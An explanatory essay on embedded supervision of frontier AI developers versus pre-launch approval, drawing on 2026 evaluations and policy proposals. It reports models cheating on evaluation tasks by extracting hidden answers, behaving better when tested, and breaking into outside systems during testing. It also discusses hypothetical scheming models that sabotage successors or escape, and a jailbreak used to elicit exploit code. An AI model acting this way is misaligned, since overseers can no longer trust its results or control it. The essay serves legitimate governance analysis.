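# Embedded Supervision of AI Developers as an Alternative to Review Before Launch

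## Two ways to oversee a dangerous technology

Embedded supervision of AI developers is a proposed form of oversight in which outsiders monitor a company continuously, with standing access to its staff, systems and records. Banks and nuclear plants have had similar supervision for decades. So far, outside checks of advanced AI have mostly been pre-launch reviews of a model at one point before its release, ending in a decision or a report.

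The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Proposals differ on which companies to cover. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would start with those that build the most capable systems, as judged by computing power or some other technical measure.

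A model exists well before its launch. During training, the developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints, and staff test some of them. Often the company then uses the model itself, for instance to write code or to help with research on the next model. This internal deployment can begin long before any customer sees the product. Public release comes last, sometimes in steps. OpenAI, for example, first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026, to a limited set of trusted organisations.

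### Who tests a model, and with what

Company staff do the first round of testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or working with pathogens, and then assess whether the safeguards against misuse are good enough. Outside assessors can confirm or supplement either stage.

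OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes such a capability test for hacking. Under criteria the company set out before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a model counts as "Critical" if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts as "Critical" if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a person supplies only the goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company then required the model to pass tests of its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) before internal use, restricted that use at first, and paused work that did not meet the new safeguards. These measures constrained OpenAI's work, but the company imposed them itself and decided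 when to lift them.

Government institutes also test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has since turned towards the science of measurement. Developers' cooperation with governments can be voluntary even for the strongest models. For example, Google took Gemini 4 Argon through a voluntary US process for pre-release access, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

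Nonprofit organisations make up much of the rest. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how well models handle long tasks on their own, and SecureBio studies what they can do in biology. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which lets outsiders query the model while it stays on the company's servers. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which lacks the usual filters and has no trained tendency to refuse requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and received written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

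What testers can learn depends heavily on which versions of a model they receive. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off the biology filters, but the model itself still refused so many steps of a protein-design test that the testers could conclude little from the rest. Two months later they had a railfree version of the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how that version found a way past a commercial screening program for DNA orders in the large majority of attempts, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. The version meant for launch refused the task outright, so a tester with only that version would not have learned that the model had this ability.

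Access is often worse than this. Testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they frequently share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap.

### What a report can stop

None of the outside reviews described above gave the reviewer power over the launch. A tester can report a problem to the company, which can then fix it, postpone the release or go ahead. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires third-party evaluation; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers. A pre-launch review can block a release only if someone has the power to withhold approval.

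The company may also have a say over what the public learns. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. Some testers allow companies less control. SecureBio, for example, lets developers flag confidential business information for removal but does not let them cut a result because it looks bad.

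An outside tester's report works by persuasion and, where the tester can publish, by embarrassment. A company that knows an outsider will describe a flaw in public has a reason to fix it first. But that reason is weakest when the company has the most to lose from delay, since a rival's launch can easily hurt it more than a critical paragraph in a technical document.

### The short window

Reviewers usually meet a model when it is nearly finished and the launch date is close. The short window is the days or weeks they get with it. Three cases from 2026 give the scale:

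- SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours between them in open-ended conversation with the model, alongside the automated tests.
- METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in the run-up to its September launch.
- SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and, as NPR reported, received four.

The Astra case is the starkest because it can be compared with a standard. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio got a fifth of that for the first OpenAI model at the company's highest level of hacking ability, and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, so the standard is partly its own. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that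 outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Regulators, by contrast, commonly spend years certifying a new airliner or reactor design.

Testers accept such terms mostly because they have nothing to bargain with. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies provide access to their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to maintain good relations with them. He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to that dependence.

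More testing time would help, but it would not solve every problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its score therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, and a longer test may not fix that.

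A separate complaint about review before launch is that it comes too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a check on the final checkpoint could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research was on the way to becoming an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing still holds, because a review window twice as long would open after the incident if it began at the same stage.

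### What makes supervision embedded

Three features define embedded supervision, and an overseer can have any of them without the others.

Most proposals start with rights to information. Wills describes supervisors who read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more data when something looks odd. At an AI company, the usual benchmark is employee-level access, which means roughly the same access to internal tools, documents and colleagues as the company's own risk staff have. An overseer can have these rights without being permanently present at the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed powers for the European Commission to get every level of access that a provider grants its own employees. The Commission would use these powers when it evaluates a model.

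Continuity means that the overseer keeps learning about the developer between major events, through regular reports, routine meetings, unscheduled questions, and occasional in-depth study of a single subject. Market regulators have a limited form of continuity because their software scans every trade, which works without anyone knowing a particular firm well.

Unlike software, dedicated staff can follow the same company long enough to learn how it makes decisions and whom to ask. In banking, this role belongs to the examiner, a public official who supervises a particular bank and can demand information and corrections. The nearest counterpart at an AI company is an embedded evaluator, a member of a private or nonprofit body who has standing access inside the firm but no legal powers.

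Embedded supervision doesn't require physical presence. Nuclear inspectors keep offices at power plants because the pumps and valves are there. Some bank regulators place examiners in the banks' offices, while others mostly work from their own. Working on site also doesn't make oversight continuous. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They saw internal code and used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four assessors run longer, with six people from Apollo Research on site for four months. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements still fall short of employee-level access.

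### When, what and who

People debating AI oversight often fail to separate three questions: when the check happens, what the overseer checks, and who has the power to stop something.

Oversight can begin well before public launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact contents, with an auditor. The developer could then use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Oversight can also continue after release. Aviation authorities collect in-service data, the records of how a released system is used and how it fails, and can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair, limit or ground a type of aircraft or part already in service.

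A check can examine a single model or a whole company. METR did both at Anthropic within a few weeks. Its September review ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, through five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the whole company, using non-public evidence from inside it. The difference matters because some dangers lie in a company's procedures. Testing through an API will not reveal whether the company's monitoring covers every place where a model runs, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

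Supervisors differ from observers in having the power to stop something. Wills defines government supervision as information-gathering combined with discretionary authority, the freedom to judge when and how to step in. The supervisors he describes could start with informal advice, then delay a deployment, demand changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. In banking, a common step between advice and punishment is the supervisory finding, a formal notice that a firm must correct a stated weakness.

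| Type of oversight | When the check happens | What the overseer checks | Who can stop something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Once, before release or before internal deployment | Usually one model | The body that grants or refuses approval |
| Periodic audit | At set intervals | Usually a company's practices, against a written standard | The company, or a regulator that acts on the audit |
| Embedded evaluator | Continuously, while the agreement lasts | A company, including its unreleased models | The company |
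| Bank examiner | Continuously, with no end date | A bank and how it manages its risks | The examiner's agency, by law |

Today's voluntary pre-launch reviews happen at the same stage as a gate and examine the same thing, but only the company can stop the launch. An embedded evaluator sees far more than those reviewers but has no more power to stop anything. People who call for "embedded" oversight sometimes seem to be thinking of bank examiners, but the 2026 agreements at AI companies provide something different.

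### Four views

There are four main positions in the debate. Advocates of required approval want developers to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and wait for approval before proceeding. Wills and others would put public supervisors inside the developers, with standing access and the legal power to intervene at any stage. Some who accept the case for standing access would give it to independent evaluators instead of government staff. Those who fear capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of the firm it oversees, tend to prefer published rules and periodic audits, which keep the overseer at a distance.

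## The case for a required approval before launch

Today a US developer may release a frontier model unless an official finds a legal way to stop it. Supporters of required approval want the developer to have to wait until a regulator approves the model. The United States already has this rule for new drugs, which a company cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this "approval regulation." The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. It needs the power to require tests because it would otherwise have little to base a refusal on, and the power to refuse because the company would otherwise decide what to do about the results.

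### Why make the developer wait

Much of the case for required approval is that it shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Without it, a regulator who worries about a model has to show that it is dangerous, although the company knows far more about it. If a model could not be released on weak evidence, the developer would have a reason to produce more. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests that this duty to produce evidence could help with the opacity and unreliability of AI systems. Carpenter and Ezell expect firms to test more than they would choose to, because the regulator probably sets a higher standard for release than the firm does. They add that most of the cost of required approval comes from those tests rather than from the decision itself.

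Required approval also gives the regulator leverage, because a company that wants to launch needs the regulator's consent. After launch, the regulator has to take a product away from paying customers or impose a fine, and the AI Now Institute argues that rich technology firms often budget for fines. In medicine, the leverage extends beyond a single product because new drugs earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a good reputation with the regulator can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. AI developers replace their best models within months, which should make them care about the next approval at least as much as drug companies do.

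Drug companies' behavior after approval fits this account. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. Some of the remaining studies may have stalled for innocent reasons, but a regulator has less to bargain with after it has granted approval.

Another argument for required approval is that courts can review the decision. The regulator has to give reasons for its yes or no, and a judge can check them against the evidence the developer submitted. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that considers FDA-style approval of AI deeply flawed, concedes that such a process has to rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and that it offers due process and oversight by Congress.

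Finally, some releases are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, and a later order to withdraw the model will not remove those copies.

### Who proposes what

The most prominent supporter of required approval is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that the rules would cover. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Anthropic had previously backed transparency laws instead. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed the real ones. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how well frontier AI could break into computer systems.

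Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. It could run the tests itself or authorise private organisations to do so and inspect their work.

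Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposed thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small competitors. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. However, a growing competitor would become subject to the rules just as it became a competitive threat.

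The framework is milder than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. It lists four violations that would let an agency act:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

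The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests safeguards against overreach, such as requiring the agency to go to court for any remedy and barring it from acting on its own view of the risk.

These provisions do not require a developer to wait for the evaluator before releasing a model. The developer would publish a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, when it released a much more capable model. The evaluator would review the company's wider risk report, which might appear only every six months. A model could therefore reach customers before anyone outside the company had assessed it. Anthropic is proposing a power to stop releases, but its framework would not require approval for any release.

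*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) comes closer to requiring approval before launch. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under a government agency's supervision. Thomas wants an equivalent for AI. Each model would have to pass safety tests before a member company could deploy it, even internally. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. By July 2026, he reports, Google had adopted the idea and the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. But he finds that the proposals so far do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a decision, so the right to appeal is still mostly theoretical.

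### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

While these proposals circulated, the US government was already controlling releases without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an order requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

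The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the main legal basis. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

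The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. John (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* that Amazon researchers had used it to make the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including competitors' models, would respond to similar requests.

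The two sides settled in private talks. Lutnick first let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 started to return the next day, after an interruption of about 18 days, while Mythos 5 went back only to vetted US organisations. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required such an approval. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, relaying Politico, adds that Anthropic agreed to detect risks better, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future releases. If so, the government used the controls to gain influence over later models.

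OpenAI faced similar pressure and delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group ARI, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on "unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may be too strong, since the Cato Institute and Thomas discuss only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

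The complaint about criteria is harder to dismiss. The Cato Institute objects that outsiders don't know what made these models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. It calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and says the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

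Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. In March the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court when the order arrived. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but if the department had been required to apply published criteria, it could have shown that the dispute played no part.

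Supporters of required approval can fairly say that the lack of a statutory process led to an improvised one. Anthropic took this position during the suspension, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

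The episode is much weaker evidence that a required approval would have caught the problem. Anthropic says government officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. A formal review relying on the same tests would presumably have led to approval too. The government also kept its leverage after launch, because Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled and the company could withdraw it on the day of the order.

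### What a gate can miss

Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model keeps changing after approval. Developers and customers can train it further or connect it to software that lets it use tools, and either change may alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell therefore doubt that regulators can easily say which product they have approved, or when a modified version counts as new. Fable 5, for example, came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models, so the product that Lutnick "approved" was different from the one Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier.

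A deeper problem is that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, which Carpenter and Ezell count among the greatest obstacles to approval regulation. Drug regulators, by contrast, know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens from large samples. Carpenter and Ezell recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model could likewise pass its tests and be approved because nobody had thought to test for the failure that mattered.

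This weakens the burden-of-proof argument in particular, because a developer can meet the burden only if somebody can say what evidence would be enough. If nobody can, the regulator must either refuse every powerful model or accept whatever tests exist, which makes approval a formality. The regulator is more likely to accept the tests when a company has billions of dollars at stake in the launch.

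Short review deadlines are another reason to require approval. A legal requirement would not by itself give reviewers more time, but a regulator with a veto could delay a launch. Anthropic's framework would also help, because it treats too little time or access as a violation in itself, though it doesn't specify how much is enough. Long reviews have drawbacks too. Amodei complains in the same essay that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators, and AI models would be obsolete long before then.

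Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is unworkable. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became mandatory only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI regulators to learn through lighter rules in a similar way, but admit that the worst harms might leave no chance to learn from a mistake. *Certified Safe* (2024), which is more favourable to approval regulation, also recommends that governments do groundwork before applying it to frontier models.

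Approval at launch also comes after any internal deployment. Defenders reply that the law could require approval earlier. Carpenter and Ezell discuss approval for large training runs, for some later modifications, and for the data centres that train and store the models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, suggest a licence to deploy a frontier model and potentially another to develop it. Regulators could enforce such rules partly through the companies that supply computing power, since a large training run is hard to hide from them. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would have to judge the company's security, its plans and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

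The other reply is to require a new approval after every major change. One possible trigger comes from Anthropic's framework, which calls for a new system card when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A law could require a regulator's approval at the same points. However, the developer would usually be the first to know that it had reached one, and would have a strong incentive to call the change minor.

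Someone therefore has to keep watch between approvals. ARI would give that job to a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Under its blueprint, the burden of proof would also not be tied to the launch date. Whenever there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop until the dispute is resolved. In emergencies, the burden would fall on the government. Senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

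## The case for a public supervisor inside the company

Advocates of public supervision think much of the danger from a frontier model arises in the months before launch, when it is still in training or only staff are using it.

### What can go wrong before a launch

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and the version staff use may have stronger abilities, broader access or weaker safety filters than the one customers get.

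The worst outcomes under discussion start when a company uses one model to help build the next. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) consider a company that automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could gain access to more and more resources through its research tasks without anyone noticing. Michael Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that it could undermine the alignment of more powerful successors or copy itself out of the company. Thieves could also steal a model before its release.

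A launch review comes too late to prevent sabotage, escape or theft during development. If a scheming model has tampered with its successor's training, the reviewer has only a few days to find the tampering from the outside, without having seen the training. If the model has escaped or a foreign government has stolen it, refusing permission to launch won't contain it.

A rule that applies only at public release would not cover a system that is never released. A company whose AI speeds up its own research has a reason to keep its best model to itself, since selling access would help competitors. Stix and colleagues expect that some systems may stay internal for as long as they are in use. They worry that a company could gain great economic and political power this way before the public or the government knew.

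These scenarios are still mostly conjecture. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. Although that is very different from a model corrupting its successor, it shows that a model can do serious harm while it is still being tested.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that companies could still avoid some obligations by calling an internal system "research". It also describes a circular problem in which regulators need to know which internal systems exist in order to oversee them, but can get that information only through oversight.

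Reporting duties also leave the company to decide which incidents it must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian health portal a month later. LawAI thinks unclear law may partly explain this. A supervisor who could read the company's incident log would not have to rely on the company's interpretation of the law to learn about incidents.

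### Why access comes with discretion

The fullest case for such a supervisor is *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a law article by Peter Wills. He grants that supervisors can have a lot of power with limited accountability, so he would use them only where supervision could achieve the goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks supervising frontier AI developers meets all three conditions.

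Wills defines supervision as information-gathering and discretion, and the two are hard to separate. A supervisor who may ask for anything has to choose what to ask for, and nobody can write those choices into a rule beforehand, because the supervisor does not yet know what will look odd. If the questions were published, the company would also know what to tidy up.

Discretion over penalties, by contrast, gives the company a reason to answer. Wills would let supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the deployment of a frontier model, though they usually would not need to. A company that is open about a problem can expect lighter treatment, while one that stalls can expect a deeper investigation and perhaps an order. Without that threat, a supervisor could know exactly what was going wrong and be unable to stop it.

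Bank regulators' powers go further still. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, says in iFeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) that they can, among other things, order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. She does not see what an overseer inside an AI company would do without such authority.

Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first, the supervisor could just learn how each developer works and pass good safety practices from one to another. Wills sees this as a way to prepare for risks that may never arrive, without writing rigid rules for them now. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the supervisor could stagger its release to give critical institutions time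 to adapt.

The hardest of Wills's three tests to meet is that nothing else would work. The internal-deployment argument is a good reason to doubt approval at launch, but a weaker reason to doubt approval before internal use or strict audits of how a company runs its models. Wills has to show that these would also fail, and his best reason is that officials cannot yet write a good standard for either. Critics, especially advocates of published rules, answer that if nobody can write the standard, companies won't know how to comply with the supervisor's wishes either.

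### Do AI companies resemble banks and reactors?

Most industries rely on scheduled inspections and standard reports. Bennett argues that only finance and nuclear power have continuous supervision dedicated to particular firms. He identifies five conditions that the two industries share: firms can game fixed tests, outsiders find them hard to understand, safety can deteriorate fast, accidents do great damage, and there are few firms to watch. He believes frontier AI meets all five, though it fits some better than others.

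A company that knows what a test contains can game it by preparing for the test and neglecting the danger behind it. Bennett isn't sure what makes an industry prone to gaming, though AI probably is, given the money at stake. In AI, unlike in banking, the product itself may also game the test. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists a system that can read the check and plan around it among the cases where older forms of oversight break down. The freedom to ask new questions helps a supervisor deal with an evasive company, but it helps less with a model that recognises any question as a test, so the supervisor would also need logs of the model's ordinary work.

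**Complexity.** Large banks are among the most opaque organisations in the world, and a regulator needs several full-time people just to keep up with one. AI companies are also large, and even their own researchers understand the technology poorly. Banks and reactors have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but frontier models do not. Bennett takes the lack of such a measure as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. It seems a good reason to collect information, but a weaker reason to give officials power over a launch, because a supervisor without an agreed measure would struggle to justify an order that the company disputes.

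Frequent observation is useful when a firm can become unsafe between inspections, as AI developers clearly can. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early call for registration and reporting duties, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. AI may even change too fast for supervision based on the banking approach, which developed around slower-changing firms. An examiner who plans the year's work in January may find by June that the AI model in the plan is out of date.

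Dedicated staff are expensive, so the harm they might prevent has to be large to justify hiring them. Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least comparable to those of finance and nuclear power. Wills concedes that many of these risks, especially the most serious, are speculative. A reader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could accept the rest of the argument and still find the cost unjustified.

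An embedded supervisor would have few companies to cover. Bennett counts between three and six US companies at the AI frontier, compared with 54 US nuclear power plants and the eight bank holding companies that get the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision. The number of frontier companies could grow as the technology gets cheaper to reproduce, in which case he would reserve close supervision for the top tier. Bennett's count also leaves out foreign developers. *Who Can Say No?* says the comparison with bank supervisors fails at national borders, and a US supervisor could not give orders to a Chinese company. Bennett proposes an international body to check national supervisors against common standards, as happens in banking and nuclear energy, but no such body exists for AI.

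Bennett also warns against his own method. Banks and nuclear plants may have close supervision for political reasons, such as public fear after nuclear accidents, and the existence of a regime does not prove that it was designed well. He suspects that nuclear power is over-regulated compared with other industries. Any two industries also share many features, and two cases are too few to tell which of those features made supervision necessary. The five conditions are reasons to consider supervision for AI, but showing that supervision works in banks and reactors requires separate evidence about what the inspectors there find and fix.

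### Regulating the company instead of the model

Supervisors would also need a legal definition of whom they supervise. Wills's example of a trigger, the computing power used in training, no longer works well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, illustrates the problem with SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. In the same month OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computation on each answer, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The smaller model would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

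Counting the operations is difficult too. Developers generate artificial training data with other models, restart failed runs and discard experiments, so a law would have to state which of these count. A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, and their sample statute covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Anthropic's later framework also uses this threshold. Spending is easier for legislators to follow than training methods, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. A developer might try to split into smaller firms to stay under the threshold, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and the split would be obvious with so few developers.

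Ball and Ramakrishnan's deeper reason is that many risks do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a training method. Two models that are each fairly safe might be dangerous together, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other knows how to make a biological weapon. To illustrate, they contrast drugs with banking. A drug already on the market does not usually become riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

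Under repeated approvals, the developer decides when a model has changed enough to count as new. Regulating the company also eases this problem. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, the developer would report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using, and would report major decisions in between. The developer would still have to judge which decisions were major, but it could not avoid reporting altogether by calling a new model an update.

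Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the company is the right thing to oversee, but they do not endorse a particular form of oversight. They describe a range of possible duties, from public disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection of the kind nuclear plants face, and say that they might disagree with each other about which to choose. Their argument therefore supports part of Wills's case, but someone who accepts it could still prefer published reports to a supervisor on the premises.

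### A supervisor's year

No government has tried this at an AI company. Bank practice and the proposals for AI suggest what it might look like.

An AI supervisor would start the year by writing a plan. The Federal Reserve writes one for each large bank and later assesses how well its own supervision went. Its examiners mostly check whether the bank has sound ways to find and manage its risks, and leave the managing to the bank. An AI supervisor would likewise begin by examining the developer's procedures: who decides that a checkpoint is ready for internal use, what evidence they look at, and who can overrule them.

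The supervisor's staff would spend most of their time reading reports. Large banks file daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. ARI would have AI developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, and again whenever something material changes. A weekly report might list the models in internal use and what each has permission to do.

Automated feeds would cover some of what the supervisor's examiners miss. The developer's monitoring software already flags suspicious behaviour by its AI agents, and the company could send those alerts to the supervisor, along with data on how it uses its computing power. This software catches only what it is set up to detect, so it cannot replace people who talk to the company's staff. Bank examiners meet everyone from directors to specialists and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" At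 an AI developer, the answers could reveal that a safety team lost an argument, which no standard form would record.

A few times a year, the team would study one subject in depth. It might repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result, or examine one of the areas that Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider central to internal use: monitoring AI agents, limiting what they may do, and aligning the models. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, would add stress tests, as he writes in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. The company's staff would face a scenario they had not seen before, such as an AI system that has taken control of a power grid or a payment network, and would have to show that they could override it or shut it down.

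Suppose the alerts from one group of research agents stop. The supervisor asks why, and the company says it moved the agents to new servers. The supervisor investigates and finds that the monitoring software was never installed there and that the agents have been editing training code unmonitored for three weeks. The supervisor issues a finding with a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company misses the deadline, the supervisor orders it to take the agents off that work until the monitoring runs. If the company ignores the order, it could lose its licence.

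The example assumes that the supervisor notices. Even dozens of officials could not read everything a developer produces, so they would depend on summaries that the company writes, and employees could keep secrets by talking in person. Banks forbid staff to discuss work on private messaging services to prevent this kind of concealment, but the ban does little to stop private conversations in person. Bennett replies that regulators see even less under every other form of regulation. He is right, but a supervisor's silence is still only modest evidence that nothing is wrong.

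### How many supervisors?

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. At that rate, supervising five AI developers would take 75 to 100 people. This figure is illustrative and depends heavily on how many companies the law covers. Bennett's lowest count is three, while Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten.

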